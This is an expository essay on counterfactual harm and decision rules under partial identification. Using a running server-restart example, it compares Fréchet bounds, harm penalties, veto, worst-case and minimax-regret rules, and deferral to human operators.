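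### Narrowing the range

Recording more about each server can narrow the bounds on the share harmed. Suppose that in the case with equal rates, half the fleet is old and half is new. Old servers fail 80 per cent of the time after a restart and 20 per cent of the time otherwise, and for new servers the rates are reversed. The Fréchet bounds then put the share harmed between 60 and 80 per cent for old servers and between 0 and 20 per cent for new ones. Averaging these gives 30 to 50 per cent for the whole fleet, whereas the lower bound was zero when age was ignored. *Nonparametric Identification and Inference for Counterfactual Distributions with Confounding* (2026) proves that averaging the bounds over groups never gives a wider range than ignoring the groups.

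Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, proves that the averaged bounds are also sharp, given the recorded characteristics. If p1(z) and p0(z) are the rates of the bad outcome in group z, the ends of the range are:

- lowest share harmed: the average over groups of max(0, p1(z) − p0(z))
- highest share harmed: the average over groups of min(p1(z), 1 − p0(z))

The share is identified only if, in practically every group, the outcome of at least one of the two actions is certain. Even if owners choose the better action for each group, by restarting only their new servers, they could be making the wrong choice for up to 20 per cent of the fleet. The data are always consistent with such a policy harming nobody, but they rarely prove this.

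Kallus applied the bounds to a French experiment in which unemployed people received standard benefits alone, or with counselling from either a public service or a private provider. The outcome was whether they found work within six months. Moving everyone from private to public counselling would slightly raise the average employment rate, so a policymaker might well do it, especially if it saved money. The lower bound on the share of people this would harm was zero without data on personal characteristics, but above zero with that data, as was the lower end of its confidence interval. Some people who would have found work with private counselling would therefore stay unemployed. The same was true of moving people from standard benefits to either kind of counselling. The lower bounds were a few per cent at most, while the upper bounds were near a quarter. The study establishes that these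 changes would harm some people, but gives little information about how many or which ones.

Assumptions can narrow the range further. Hashimoto, Kawakami and Tian (2026), in *Bounds and Identification of Joint Probabilities of Potential Outcomes and Observed Variables*, review a family called monotonicity assumptions. The simplest is that the action never harms anyone, which is what the engineer's assurance above relies on. If the outage rate is 0.05 with restarts and 0.10 without, restarting would then rescue exactly 5 per cent of servers. A weaker version, which they credit to Mueller and Pearl, limits the share harmed. If that share is at most 1 per cent, restarting rescues between 5 and 6 per cent. A trial can refute the simplest version, by finding more outages with restarts than without, but cannot confirm it. Nor can that version be used to show that an action is harmless, because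 it already assumes so.

### Building harm into an agent's objective

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) argue in *Counterfactual harm* that automated decision-makers need a measure of this kind of harm. They imagine a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills 20 per cent. Both have a recovery rate of 80 per cent, but only Treatment 2 kills patients who would have recovered untreated. They make up half of the 20 per cent it kills, so it harms 10 per cent of all patients.

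Their definition compares what happened with what would have happened under a default action, such as giving no treatment. Suppose the agent took action a and outcome y followed. If utility U depends only on the outcome, the harm is

h(a, y) = Σ P(Y_default = y* | a, y) × max(0, U(y*) − U(y)),

where the sum runs over the outcomes y* that the default might have produced. The max discards the cases in which the default would have been no better. Swapping the two utilities gives the benefit. Richens and colleagues prove that an action's expected utility exceeds the default's by its expected benefit minus its expected harm. An agent that maximises expected utility will therefore accept any amount of extra harm in return for the same amount of extra benefit. To change this, they subtract λ times the harm from the utility, where λ sets how averse to harm the agent is.

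Aversion to harm is different from aversion to risk. In another of their examples, Alice has invested 80 dollars and expects a return of 100 dollars, with a standard deviation of 100 dollars. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, make a clever trade that adds 10 dollars to the return for certain, or cancel the investment and give her the 80 dollars back. An assistant that maximises the expected return multiplies the investment by 20, which also multiplies any loss by 20. One that penalises variance never chooses the clever trade, however strong the penalty, because the trade leaves Alice's original risk in place. If the penalty is strong enough, it cancels the investment. An assistant averse to harm either multiplies the investment or, if its aversion is strong enough, makes the trade, which is certain to leave Alice better off.

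Their most far-reaching result applies to factual objectives, which score only the context, the action and the outcome, as ordinary reward functions do. An action is strictly harmful if another action has at least as high an expected utility and causes less expected harm. They prove that for any factual objective, some change in how the environment produces outcomes makes the best-scoring policy strictly harmful, even if the agent retrains afterwards. The proof requires that the person's preferences depend on outcomes and not just on the agent's action, and that there are at least two alternatives to the default.

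Suppose designers add a penalty for deaths after treatment 2, so that the agent prefers treatment 1, and the two treatments then swap mechanisms. Both recovery rates are still 80 per cent, so retraining changes nothing. The agent keeps prescribing treatment 1, which now kills a fifth of the patients who take it.

The theorem guarantees that a change like this exists, but not that it is likely. An agent with the harm penalty avoids the problem only if it knows the correct causal model of the new environment, which a trial would not identify here. Trials before and after the exchange give the same death rates, 20 per cent with either treatment and 50 per cent without treatment. From these rates, the Fréchet bounds show only that each treatment harms between 0 and 20 per cent of patients. Richens and colleagues state that they assume the model is known, and they discuss upper bounds on harm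 for cases where it is not.

They also tested the harm penalty on the choice of a daily dose of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug. A statistical model fitted to pooled data from randomised trials predicted how much each dose would reduce symptoms, and the default was a dose of zero. Maximising the average improvement gave a dose of 19.3 mg a day, and a harm penalty of λ = 100 lowered this to 17.3 mg. Compared with the 19.3 mg dose, a dose with 0.2 per cent less average improvement halved the expected harm, and one with 2 per cent less cut it by 90 per cent.

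These figures depend on an assumption that the trials cannot test. The model gives each patient the same random noise at every dose, so the noise cancels in a comparison between a dose and no treatment. If the noise were independent across doses, the model would fit the trials equally well but predict more harm.

### Worse off than what?

Any such measure needs a point of comparison. If Alice keeps a set of golf clubs that Bob would have liked, Bob is worse off than if she had given them to him, but few people would say she harmed him. *Counterfactual harm* avoids this result by making "no gift" the default. If Alice is a shop assistant and Bob has already paid for the clubs, the default is to hand them over, and keeping them does harm him. The definition does not determine which default is right, and for an AI system this choice can determine whether its behavior counts as harmful. If the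 default is to leave a server alone, an agent that never restarts it causes no harm by definition, even if a restart would have prevented many outages.

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, object to default actions. Suppose a doctor follows the guidelines and the patient has a rare and terrible allergic reaction to the drug. If following the guidelines is the default, then the doctor did no harm, which seems wrong. Their own definition uses a default level of welfare instead. An action harms someone if two conditions hold:

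- the person ends up below the default level
- the action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one

The second condition uses a test of actual causation that can hold some facts fixed at their actual values. This matters when one threat prevents another. If Alice robs Bob just before Eve would have, Bob is no worse off than if Alice had left him alone, because Eve would have robbed him instead. But if the fact that Eve did not rob him is held fixed, Bob would have kept his property without Alice's robbery, so Alice harmed him.

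Beckers and colleagues apply the definition to a self-driving car that steers into a safety fence to avoid a stationary car, injuring its driver, Bob. If the only alternative was to do nothing, the car harmed Bob but did not, in their terms, "strictly" harm him, because doing nothing would have injured him more. Bob replies that the car could have alerted him and that he would have steered clear. If Bob is right and the model includes this option, the car strictly harmed him. The dispute is then about which actions were available, which engineers can investigate.

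In reply, an appendix to *Counterfactual harm* points out that a different default, no treatment, gives the expected verdict in the allergic reaction case. It also argues that the rival definition counts too much as harm. In one example, an officer decides not to rescue a drowning soldier, and an enemy sharpshooter kills the soldier. Had the officer tried, a second sharpshooter would have killed the soldier instead. The rival definition holds fixed the fact that the second sharpshooter did not fire. Under that assumption a rescue would have succeeded, so the definition counts the officer's decision as a harm even though the soldier would have died either way. *Counterfactual harm* deals with robberies like Alice's by ignoring effects that pass through the other thief. As Beckers and colleagues observe, this leaves the modeller free to choose which causal paths count. Both approaches therefore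 require a judgement that data cannot supply, and an overseer should make it before seeing what the agent proposes to do.

The default matters in another way when there are more than two options. *Counterfactual Harm* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) gives an example with three tuberculosis treatments and six outcomes, ranked from death (1) to a full cure without side effects (6).

| Treatment | Outcomes |
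|---|---|
| None | death (1) for 1/6 of patients, latent infection (4) for 5/6 |
| Strong antibiotics | highly resistant infection (2) for 1/2, cure with side effects (5) for 1/2 |
| Weak antibiotics | less resistant infection (3) for 5/6, full cure (6) for 1/6 |

Compared with no treatment, strong antibiotics leave between 1/2 and 2/3 of patients better off and the rest worse off. The same is true of weak antibiotics compared with strong ones. A clinic that switched whenever a new treatment helped at least as many patients as it harmed could therefore move from no treatment to strong antibiotics, and then to weak ones. It would end up with a treatment that leaves between 2/3 and 5/6 of patients worse off than they would have been with no treatment.

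Sawant and Stensrud conclude that decision-makers should compare expected utilities instead, which always give a consistent ranking. The cycle arises because the test counts people without measuring how much they gain or lose, and because the default changes at every step. The harm-penalised utility of Richens and colleagues also avoids the cycle if the default stays the same, because it then gives each action a single score. An overseer who approves a series of updates to an AI system should therefore compare each one with the original system as well as with the previous version.

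### Should a harm caused count for more than a benefit missed?

Whether the share harmed matters for a decision depends on how one weighs the two kinds of mistake. Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang (2022), in *Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities*, work this out for a general treatment. For the server, let an outage that a restart causes count w times as much as one that it prevents. The share of servers that a restart rescues is p0 − p1 + r, so the net value of restarting is

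(p0 − p1 + r) − w × r = (p0 − p1) − (w − 1) × r.

If w = 1, the value of restarting doesn't depend on the unknown share r, and the trial's two outage rates are enough to decide. For any other w, it does depend on r. If the outage rate is 0.05 with restarting and 0.10 without, r lies between 0 and 0.05. When a caused outage counts double (w = 2), the value of restarting is between 0 and 0.05, so restarting is at least as good whatever r is. When it counts triple (w = 3), the value could be anywhere from −0.05 to 0.05, and even a perfect trial can't determine whether to restart. If outages are rare, restarting is at least as good for every possible r only if it cuts the outage rate by a factor of at least w.

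The choice of weights can have a large effect in practice. Ben-Michael and colleagues re-examined data on 5,735 intensive-care patients, 2,184 of whom had undergone right heart catheterisation, a diagnostic procedure in which doctors pass a tube into the artery to the lungs. After adjustment for patients' recorded characteristics, the procedure appeared to raise deaths within 30 days by 4.5 percentage points on average, though it may save some patients. They varied the weight given to causing a death from half to twice the weight given to saving a life. As that weight rose, the rules they derived gave the procedure to fewer patients. A rule that treats almost nobody might fail to help up to 25 per cent of patients, while one that treats almost everybody might harm up to 30 per cent.

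The case for giving harm extra weight rests on responsibility. In medical ethics, a doctor's first duty is to do no harm, and many people think that killing is worse than letting die. The case against is that the extra weight can lead to more deaths. *Russian roulette* (Gelman and Mikhaeil, 2024) describes someone who must play with a gun that kills with probability 1/6 but can switch to one that kills with probability 1/7. If the two guns are independent, there is a 5/42 chance that the new gun kills a player whom the old one would have spared, and a 6/42 chance that it spares a player whom the old one would have killed. Anyone who counts the first result double must refuse the switch, which is absurd because the new gun is less likely to kill.

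Gelman and Mikhaeil then keep the numbers but change the story to one about two antidotes for an otherwise fatal snakebite. The current antidote fails in the 1/6 of people who have a certain genetic condition, and the new one fails in a different 1/7. Switching antidotes would sacrifice particular people who would have lived, and they think a reluctance to do so is at least intelligible. For the gun, they propose treating each player's outcome as a matter of chance and applying the extra weight to the change in that player's probability of death, so that nobody counts as harmed because everyone's risk falls.

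Giving extra weight to harm seems defensible when an action makes certain people predictably worse off, and hard to justify when it lowers everyone's risk. For the server, this depends on whether a restart brings down particular machines, perhaps those with a worn disk, or whether any machine may fail by bad luck. A trial that either restarts each server once or leaves it running cannot distinguish these cases, but trying both actions repeatedly on the same servers could, provided the servers do not change in the meantime.

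An overseer who gives both mistakes equal weight only needs to resolve the confounding in the logs, and a trial is enough to do that. An overseer who gives harm three times the weight also needs to find out which servers fail because of a restart. Recording the age and condition of each machine may help more with this than doubling the size of the trial.

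## Rules for choosing when each action has a range of possible harm

Based on the logs, the probability of an outage is between 0.02 and 0.62 if the agent restarts the server and between 0.06 and 0.46 if it leaves the server alone. The agent must do one or the other. If it ignores the ranges and treats the logged outage rates as the true probabilities, it restarts the server, because the logged rate is 0.05 for restarting and 0.10 for leaving the server alone. If the hidden-signal model is true, half of those restarts end in an outage. Other rules use the ranges, and they lead to different choices for this server.

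The logs don't connect the two ranges, so any value in one can occur with any value in the other under some compatible model. In one such model, restarting is at its most harmful and leaving alone is at its least harmful.

### Discarding dominated actions

A modest rule discards an action only if it is clearly worse than another. Theorists of imprecise probability, who reason with a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, use three versions of this test:

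- Interval dominance discards an action if its lowest possible harm is above the highest possible harm of some alternative.
- Maximality discards an action if some single alternative does less expected harm in every model.
- E-admissibility keeps an action only if at least one model makes it the best of all those available.

None of these rules eliminates either action here. Each action's lowest possible harm is well below the other's highest. Restarting is the better choice under the no-signal model and the worse one under the hidden-signal model.

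The tests can give different results when there are more options. Suppose the agent could also restart the server twice, which always adds one percentage point to the risk of a single restart. The risk ranges are then 0.02–0.62 for one restart and 0.03–0.63 for two. Interval dominance keeps the double restart because these ranges overlap, while maximality discards it because it is worse than a single restart in every model. Interval dominance compares only the ranges, so it ignores the fact that both risks depend on the same unknown. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (2018) gives the general ordering, in which interval dominance is the weaker test.

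E-admissibility is stricter still, and *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) notes that it never keeps an action that maximality discards. Suppose the engineers have narrowed the set to the no-signal and hidden-signal models, and a partial restart has an outage probability of 0.09 in the first and 0.30 in the second. Maximality keeps the partial restart because it is better than leaving the server alone in the first model and better than a full restart in the second. E-admissibility drops it because it is not the best option in either model or under any weighting of the two. *Archimedean Choice Functions* (2020) points out that both tests reduce to maximising expected utility if the set contains only one distribution.

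These tests are hard to object to, but they rarely eliminate an action. The natural bounds on the difference between two actions always include zero, so the agent cannot rule out either restarting or not restarting by collecting more logs of the same kind.

### The veto rule, and doing nothing as an action

The veto rule forbids an action if any model in the set gives it a harm probability above a threshold. At a threshold of 0.1, it forbids both restarting the server and leaving it alone, because their harm probabilities could be 0.62 and 0.46, respectively.

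An agent that responds by doing nothing breaks the rule, because the rule forbids leaving the server alone. Refusing to act is a safe option when the proposal is to release a chemical or launch a rocket, but not when a server may be about to fail or a patient will get worse without treatment.

Exempting inaction from the veto hides this problem and can make the outcome worse. Given the engineer's assurance that a restart never causes an extra outage, the ranges of possible harm were 0.02–0.08 for restarting the server and 0.08–0.46 for leaving it alone. A veto at 0.1 that applies to both options permits the restart and forbids leaving the server alone. An agent that exempts inaction could still leave it alone.

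When the veto forbids every option, the agent needs something else to do, such as a fallback with a known rate of harm. The veto also blocks any action that nobody has tried, including a new safety measure, because its range of possible harm under the natural bounds is 0 to 1.

### Testing the argument for the veto

Bengio proposes a veto of this kind for AI systems and argues that it would be perfectly safe if the system kept track of every plausible hypothesis. His own test also takes into account how probable each hypothesis is. Without that refinement, the argument is:

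1. The true model is in the set.
2. No model in the set gives the action a harm probability above the threshold.
3. So the action's true harm probability is not above the threshold.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so any doubt has to be about whether they are true.

Premise 1 is most secure when the set rests on few assumptions. The natural bounds, for example, assume little more than that the logs still describe the server. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) uses the name Law of Decreasing Credibility for the general principle that stronger assumptions make an inference less credible. But a set built on few assumptions nearly always contains a model that predicts harm, which tends to make premise 2 false. The engineer's assurance makes premise 2 true for a restart. If the hidden-signal model is true, however, the assurance also removes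 the true model from the set, and the veto allows a restart with a harm probability of 0.50.

Manski gives an example of how easily this can happen. Data from three clinicians put the survival rate under a treatment at 0.4–0.7, 0.2–0.6 and 0.5–1. If all their patients respond alike, the true rate lies in all three ranges, so it is between 0.5 and 0.6 and at most half of the patients die. A rule against treatments that might kill more than 55 per cent of patients would then permit this one, although it would forbid it based on the first two clinicians' data alone. But if the third clinician just has healthier patients, the combined range is wrong, and up to 80 per cent of the second clinician's patients could die. Manski says researchers make such assumptions because their colleagues and the public reward definite answers. Designers who want their agent to be allowed to act have a similar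 incentive to make them.

A learned system can also fail premise 1 when it generates hypotheses. Bengio wants to train a neural network to generate hypotheses in proportion to their plausibility. Including some false ones only makes the agent more cautious than it needs to be, but if the network leaves out the true one, the agent can be confidently wrong about harm. Drawing more hypotheses from the same network will not expose the gap, because the network almost never produces the missing ones. Bengio suggests also searching with a more exploratory generator and making sure the network covers all the theories in the human literature, so that it misses only what people have also missed. This would help a lot with known hazards but less with the server, where the operators may have used the signal by feel and never written it down.

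Premise 2 covers every model in the set, so a search that finds no harmful model does not prove it. Suppose the threshold is 0.6, so that the veto should forbid a restart. An agent checks 20 models, drawing the unknown outage rate for restarts against the signal uniformly between 0 and 1. Only 1 draw in 30 gives a harm probability above 0.6, so the agent would find no harmful model and wrongly permit the restart about half the time. With many unknowns, the share of models above the threshold can be far smaller. Bengio would prefer a mathematical proof that no harmful model exists, and treats heuristic search as second best. For problems that fit a linear programme, a dual solution provides such a proof.

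Even when both premises hold, the conclusion applies only to a single action. An agent that takes 100 independent actions, each with a 1 per cent chance of disaster, has a 63 per cent chance of causing at least one. The threshold therefore has to depend on how often the agent will act.

### The worst-case rule

The worst-case rule chooses the action whose highest possible harm is lowest. That harm is 0.46 for leaving the server alone and 0.62 for restarting it, so the agent leaves the server alone. Choosing between the two at random would not help, because any chance of a restart raises the highest possible harm above 0.46.

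Unlike the veto, this rule always selects an option, but that option may not be safe. No option available to the agent guarantees an outage probability below 0.46. Choosing the option with the best guarantee can also lead to more outages. If the no-signal model is true, leaving the server alone doubles the outage rate from 0.05 to 0.10.

A less obvious weakness is that the rule tends to favour whatever people did most often. The upper end of each action's range counts every case in which people did something else as harmful, and when harm is rare, these cases make up most of the total. Suppose the operators had restarted in 60 per cent of cases instead of 40, with the same outage rates of 5 per cent after restarting and 10 per cent after leaving alone. The upper ends would be 0.03 + 0.40 = 0.43 for restarting and 0.04 + 0.60 = 0.64 for leaving alone, so the agent would restart.

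Defensible assumptions can also reverse the choice. If restarts against the operators' judgement would fail at most 20 per cent of the time, the upper end of the range for restarting drops to 0.14 and the worst-case rule favours a restart.

### Minimax regret

Regret is the extra harm an agent does in a given model compared with the best action in that model. Minimax regret chooses so that the largest possible regret is as small as possible, and it lets the agent randomise. For the server, the calculation has four steps:

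1. The harm of restarting minus the harm of leaving alone lies between −0.44 and 0.56.
2. Let the agent restart with probability a. In the model where restarting is 0.56 worse, its expected regret is 0.56a.
3. In the model where restarting is 0.44 better, its expected regret is 0.44(1 − a).
4. Raising a increases the first figure and reduces the second. They are equal at a = 0.44, where both are about 0.25.

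Always restarting risks a regret of 0.56, and never restarting risks 0.44, so randomising cuts the largest regret nearly in half.

Under the natural bounds, the agent restarts the server with probability 0.44, which is the share of logged cases that count in favour of restarting. In 38 per cent of cases the operators restarted it and no outage followed, and in 6 per cent they left it alone and it failed.

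| Rule | Choice | Outage probability, no-signal model | Outage probability, hidden-signal model | Highest possible outage probability | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logged rates at face value | restart | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| Dominance tests | discard neither | – | – | – | – |
| Veto at 0.1 | forbid both | – | – | – | – |
| Worst-case | leave alone | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
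| Minimax regret | restart with probability 0.44 | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.25 |

The worst-case rule limits how much harm can occur, while minimax regret limits how much of that harm was avoidable. An agent following minimax regret will accept a higher ceiling on outages, 0.53 instead of 0.46, to avoid missing a possible large improvement. Its choice depends heavily on which models are in the set. If the engineers narrowed the set to the two named models, the differences would be −0.05 and 0.40, and the probability of a restart would fall to 0.11.

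### Every plan is admissible

The discussion so far has assumed that the logged frequencies are exact. In *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2025) analyze the case where the evidence is a noisy sample and the decision-maker commits to a plan before seeing it. The plan specifies the probability of adopting a new option instead of the status quo for every possible dataset. The data are normally distributed estimates with a known margin of error. For some range of the true averages being estimated, the models compatible with those averages disagree about which option is better.

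Their first theorem concerns admissibility, usually the weakest demand anyone makes of a plan. A plan is admissible if no other plan does at least as well in every model and better in at least one. Under the conditions above, every plan is admissible. The proof is short:

1. Suppose plan B beats plan A in this sense.
2. Take a data distribution that leaves the better option open. One compatible model favours the new option and another favours the status quo. Both generate the same data, so each plan adopts the new option equally often in both.
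3. If B adopted it more often than A, B would do worse in the model that favours the status quo. If B adopted it less often, B would do worse in the other. So A and B adopt it equally often on average.
4. This holds for a whole region of data distributions. Normal distributions have a property called completeness, by which two plans with the same average throughout such a region must agree on practically every dataset. B is then the same plan as A and cannot beat it.

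For the server, a plan to restart only if the number of logged outages is even would be admissible. If the effect were identified and the data were a single normally distributed estimate of it, the admissibility test would eliminate every plan except those that adopt the new option when the estimate is above some cut-off. Montiel Olea and colleagues also find it encouraging that each method researchers have proposed for such problems does better than its rivals in some models.

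The theorem depends on noise under which no estimate completely rules out any size of effect. Suppose instead that the error in the estimate is never more than 1, and the true effect is never more than 1 away from what the estimate measures. An estimate above 2 then proves that the effect is positive. Always tossing a coin is inadmissible in this case, because it does worse than a plan that tosses the coin for estimates between −2 and 2 and otherwise follows the estimate's sign.

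### The worst-case rule can ignore the data

Their second theorem shows that, under a mild condition, choosing the whole plan with the best worst case means keeping the status quo whatever the data turn out to be. No plan can beat the status quo in the models where the new option is no better, so no plan can have a better worst case than the status quo has in those models. Never adopting the new option achieves this worst case, provided that the status quo's worst case in the remaining models is no worse.

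Suppose the owners knew for certain that the server fails 10 per cent of the time when left alone. An agent using this rule would still not restart it, even after a trial of a million restarts without an outage. That result is extremely improbable but possible even if restarting is more dangerous than leaving the server alone, and if restarting is more dangerous, a plan that ever restarts the server does worse than one that never does.

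In the calculation above, the logs affected the worst-case choice because the agent used them to compute the ranges before applying the rule. If the agent instead chooses a plan before seeing any logs, both actions are certain to cause an outage in the worst case, so all plans tie. Montiel Olea and colleagues describe this as the typical result when both options could be arbitrarily bad. *Robust Bayes Treatment Choice with Partial Identification* (Aradillas Fernández, Montiel Olea and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar difference between planning in advance and deciding afterwards for rules that use a set of priors. An overseer who asks for "worst-case" behaviour should therefore specify whether the agent works out the worst case before or after seeing the logs.

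### Many minimax-regret plans, and the one that randomises least

Minimax regret uses the data, but it may not single out one plan. *Statistical Decisions and Partial Identification* (Qiu and Stoye, 2026) sets out the simplest case. The data are an estimate with standard error σ, which measures sampling error. Over many samples the estimate would average μ, but the true effect may lie up to k above or below μ, where k measures ambiguity.

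If μ = 0, the effect could be k or −k, and the data would look the same. A plan that adopts the new option with probability p then has a regret of (1 − p)k in one case and pk in the other. No plan can guarantee a largest regret below k/2. To achieve k/2, a plan must adopt half the time when μ = 0, and its regret must not exceed k/2 for any other μ. When the effect is as high as it can be, the regret is

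(k + μ) × (1 − p(μ)),

where p(μ) is the probability of adopting the new option. For this to peak at μ = 0, p must rise there at a rate of exactly 1/(2k).

The obvious plan is to adopt whenever the estimate is positive. Under this plan, the slope of p at μ = 0 is 1/(σ√(2π)), which is too steep if k is greater than σ√(π/2), or about 1.25σ. In that case, when μ is slightly below zero, the plan rejects the new option more than half the time even though the effect may be large and positive. To avoid this, the agent has to randomise. Infinitely many plans are then optimal, because many curves have the right slope at zero and keep regret within k/2 elsewhere, and any blend of two optimal plans is also optimal. When k is at most 1.25σ, the obvious plan is optimal, and the agent can act as if there were no ambiguity.

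Montiel Olea and colleagues look for the optimal plan that randomises over the narrowest range of estimates. In the one-estimate case, it is a straight line:

- never adopt if the estimate is below −k*
- always adopt if it is above k*
- in between, adopt with probability (estimate + k*)/(2k*)

Here k* is a cut-off between 0 and k that solves k* = k(1 − 2Φ(−k*/σ)), and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The cut-off is close to k when k is many times σ, and it falls towards 0 as k approaches 1.25σ. The straight line randomises least because it spreads the change in probability evenly. Any other plan with a symmetric S-shaped curve concentrates the change near zero, so it must randomise over a wider interval to avoid being too steep there. An optimal plan from earlier work, the curve Φ(estimate/√(2k²/π − σ²)), randomises for every estimate.

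The server example fits this case closely. The range for the benefit of restarting always has a width of 1, so k = 0.5. The midpoint of the range is the share of logged cases that favour restarting, minus one half, or −0.06. With 1,000 logged decisions, σ is about 0.016, so k is about 30 times σ and the agent must randomise. Both plans restart with probability 0.44. If 90 per cent of the logged cases had favoured restarting, the straight-line plan would restart with probability 0.90 and the curved plan with probability 0.84. Two overseers could therefore apply minimax regret correctly to the same logs and program different agents.

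The claim that every optimal plan randomises holds only among plans whose probability of adopting the new option never falls as the evidence for it improves. Without this restriction, a plan could replace the coin toss with an irrelevant feature of the data, such as a late decimal place. Montiel Olea and colleagues see little value in such plans. They also consider a fixed penalty for each randomised choice. If the penalty is small, the straight line is still the best of the S-shaped optimal plans and the simple cut-off plans, but if it is large, a simple cut-off can do better.

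### Why predictable choices are costly

In *Optimal Decision Rules Under Partial Identification*, Yata (2023) found an exact minimax-regret plan for a much larger class of problems, which can involve many estimates and unknowns as complicated as a whole curve. The main requirements are that the set of possible models is convex and symmetric about zero, and that the errors are normal with known variance.

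The proof reduces the full problem to its hardest simple subproblem. Let ω(ε) be the largest advantage one option could have over the other when the average signal in the data has strength ε or less. A stronger signal allows a bigger loss but makes a mistake less likely. The hardest case maximises the product of the possible loss and the probability of a mistake, ω(ε) × Φ(−ε/σ). Yata solves the problem along the single line of models that runs through this case and its mirror image, then shows that a suitable solution does no worse anywhere else, so it is optimal overall. For the server, the hardest case is a signal of zero, with a regret of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

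The agent randomises when ω(0), half the width of the range at zero signal, is large compared with sampling error. Yata explains this by imagining an opponent who knows the plan and picks the model. When the data are precise, a plan without randomisation makes the same choice almost every time, so the opponent can easily find a model in which that choice is wrong. Adding noise to the signal before acting on it prevents this. When the data are already noisy, sampling error varies the choice enough that the agent doesn't need to randomise.

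Less data therefore makes the agent more willing to restart outright, which is a safety concern. Suppose the logged advantage of restarting is 5 percentage points, and the engineers can defend a limit k on how far confounding has shifted it. With 1,000 logged decisions, the straight-line plan restarts without hedging as long as k is no more than about 5 points. With only 100 decisions, it does so until k reaches about 7.5 points, when the estimated range runs from 2.5 points worse to 12.5 points better. Few overseers would want this from an agent handling a serious hazard, although it makes sense as a defence against an opponent.

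The minimax-regret rule does not always lead to randomising when applied to real policies. Yata asked whether a programme that built primary schools in 132 villages in Burkina Faso should extend to the top 20 per cent of the villages that had been ineligible. The data could not identify the effect there, because enrolment might respond differently in lower-ranked villages. Under a plausible range of assumptions about how quickly the response changes with rank, the minimax-regret choice was not to extend the programme, given its cost.

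Qiu and Stoye applied minimax regret to the decision whether to raise the ability threshold for a Colombian student subsidy. For the smallest increase, the minimax-regret policy was never to raise it. For the largest, under their weakest assumption, the estimated loss was about 6,400 dollars for each student excluded, but the true figure could differ by up to 12,200 dollars. The policy was then to raise the threshold with a probability of 24 per cent, even though the best estimate was that this would do harm. They call this feature of minimax regret "maybe controversial".

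A decision-maker who also dislikes variability in regret has to hedge even more. Kitagawa, Lee and Qiu (*Treatment Choice, Mean Square Regret and Partial Identification*, 2023) minimise the worst-case average of squared regret and find that the best plan always splits the population between the two options. Even with no ambiguity and an estimate two standard errors above zero, the plan gives 0.7 per cent of people the option that looks worse. The split gets closer to even as the range of possible harm widens.

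### Randomising when the harm cannot be undone

A restart probability of 0.44 can mean restarting 44 per cent of a fleet or making one random choice for a single server. The case for randomising is strongest for the fleet. With 1,000 servers, the agent restarts 440. If restarting is as harmful as is consistent with the logs, and leaving servers alone is as safe as is consistent with them, the agent can expect about 306 outages, compared with 60 if it had restarted none and 620 if it had restarted all. If restarting is instead as safe as possible and leaving servers alone as harmful as possible, it can expect about 266, compared with 20 for restarting all and 460 for restarting none. In both cases about 246 outages were avoidable, and no other split lowers the maximum number of avoidable outages. The agent also learns from the outcomes, because splitting the fleet is in effect a trial.

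With one server and one draw, the agent takes one of the two actions in full, so the risk is not spread and its choice may have a regret of 0.56. The 0.25 is an average over many possible draws, and only one takes place. Relying on that average may be acceptable for an outage, which the owners can fix and which will happen again, but it is harder to justify if the harm is permanent.

The same problem remains when the harm is more serious. Suppose any outage that follows a restart also wipes the disk, and the owners count this as ten times as bad as an ordinary outage. Measured in ordinary outages, the range for a restart is 0.2 to 6.2, and the range for leaving alone is still 0.06 to 0.46. Minimax regret then gives a restart a probability of 0.26/6.40, or about 4 per cent, even though a restart has up to a 62 per cent chance of destroying the data. The probability of a restart reaches zero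 only when a wiped disk counts as at least 23 times as bad as an ordinary outage, because below that restarting is still the better choice under some compatible model.

Spreading the decision over many machines can make a catastrophe more likely. If 100 servers share one disk and each server's agent independently has a 4 per cent chance of choosing to restart, there is a 98 per cent chance that at least one server restarts. The theorems assume that total welfare is a weighted average of what happens under each option, which is false when one bad outcome is enough to ruin everything.

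There are also practical objections to randomising. Montiel Olea and colleagues mention that it is inconvenient and unfair to people who are alike but receive different treatment. An agent that may do different things in identical situations is also harder for an overseer to check. But randomising does protect against attackers when the opponent in Yata's explanation is a real person. For example, an attacker who knows exactly when an agent will restart a server can prepare for that moment.

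One way to reconcile these considerations is to apply the rules in order, as statisticians do when they first limit a test's false-alarm rate and then maximise its power. The overseer first vetoes any action that might cause irreversible harm with a probability above the threshold, then lets the agent choose among the rest by minimax regret. In the disk example, a restart could wipe the disk with a probability of 0.62, so a veto at 0.1 forbids it. Leaving the server alone never wipes the disk, so it passes, even though it may lead to an ordinary outage 46 per cent of the time. The veto forbade both actions when it covered every outage, but it leaves the agent an action to choose when it covers only a harm that at least one available action cannot cause.

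## Staying with a known baseline or handing the decision back

The rules above choose only among actions the agent could take itself. The server's owners can also leave the decision to the human operators, whose decisions led to an outage in 8 per cent of logged cases. The operators' way of deciding is the baseline policy, and its rate of harm is a frequency in the logs, so it is 0.08 in every compatible model. Instead of minimising harm, the agent can adopt the weaker aim of doing no worse than the operators it would replace, and hand the decision back to them whenever it cannot show that it would meet that aim.

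### Deferring and imitating

An agent might try to match the operators' outage rate by copying them, restarting the server at random 40 per cent of the time. But the agent lacks any unrecorded signal they used, so the natural bounds put its outage rate between 0.044 and 0.524. The lower figure applies if the opposite action would have prevented every outage in the logs, in which case ignoring the operators' judgement helps. The agent is certain to match their rate only if their choices carried no information about the server beyond what the logs record, and nobody can check this from the logs.

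| Option | Lowest possible outage rate | Highest possible outage rate | No-signal model | Hidden-signal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defer to the operators | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Imitate their 40/60 mix | 0.044 | 0.524 | 0.08 | 0.26 |
| Always restart | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Never restart | 0.06 | 0.46 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
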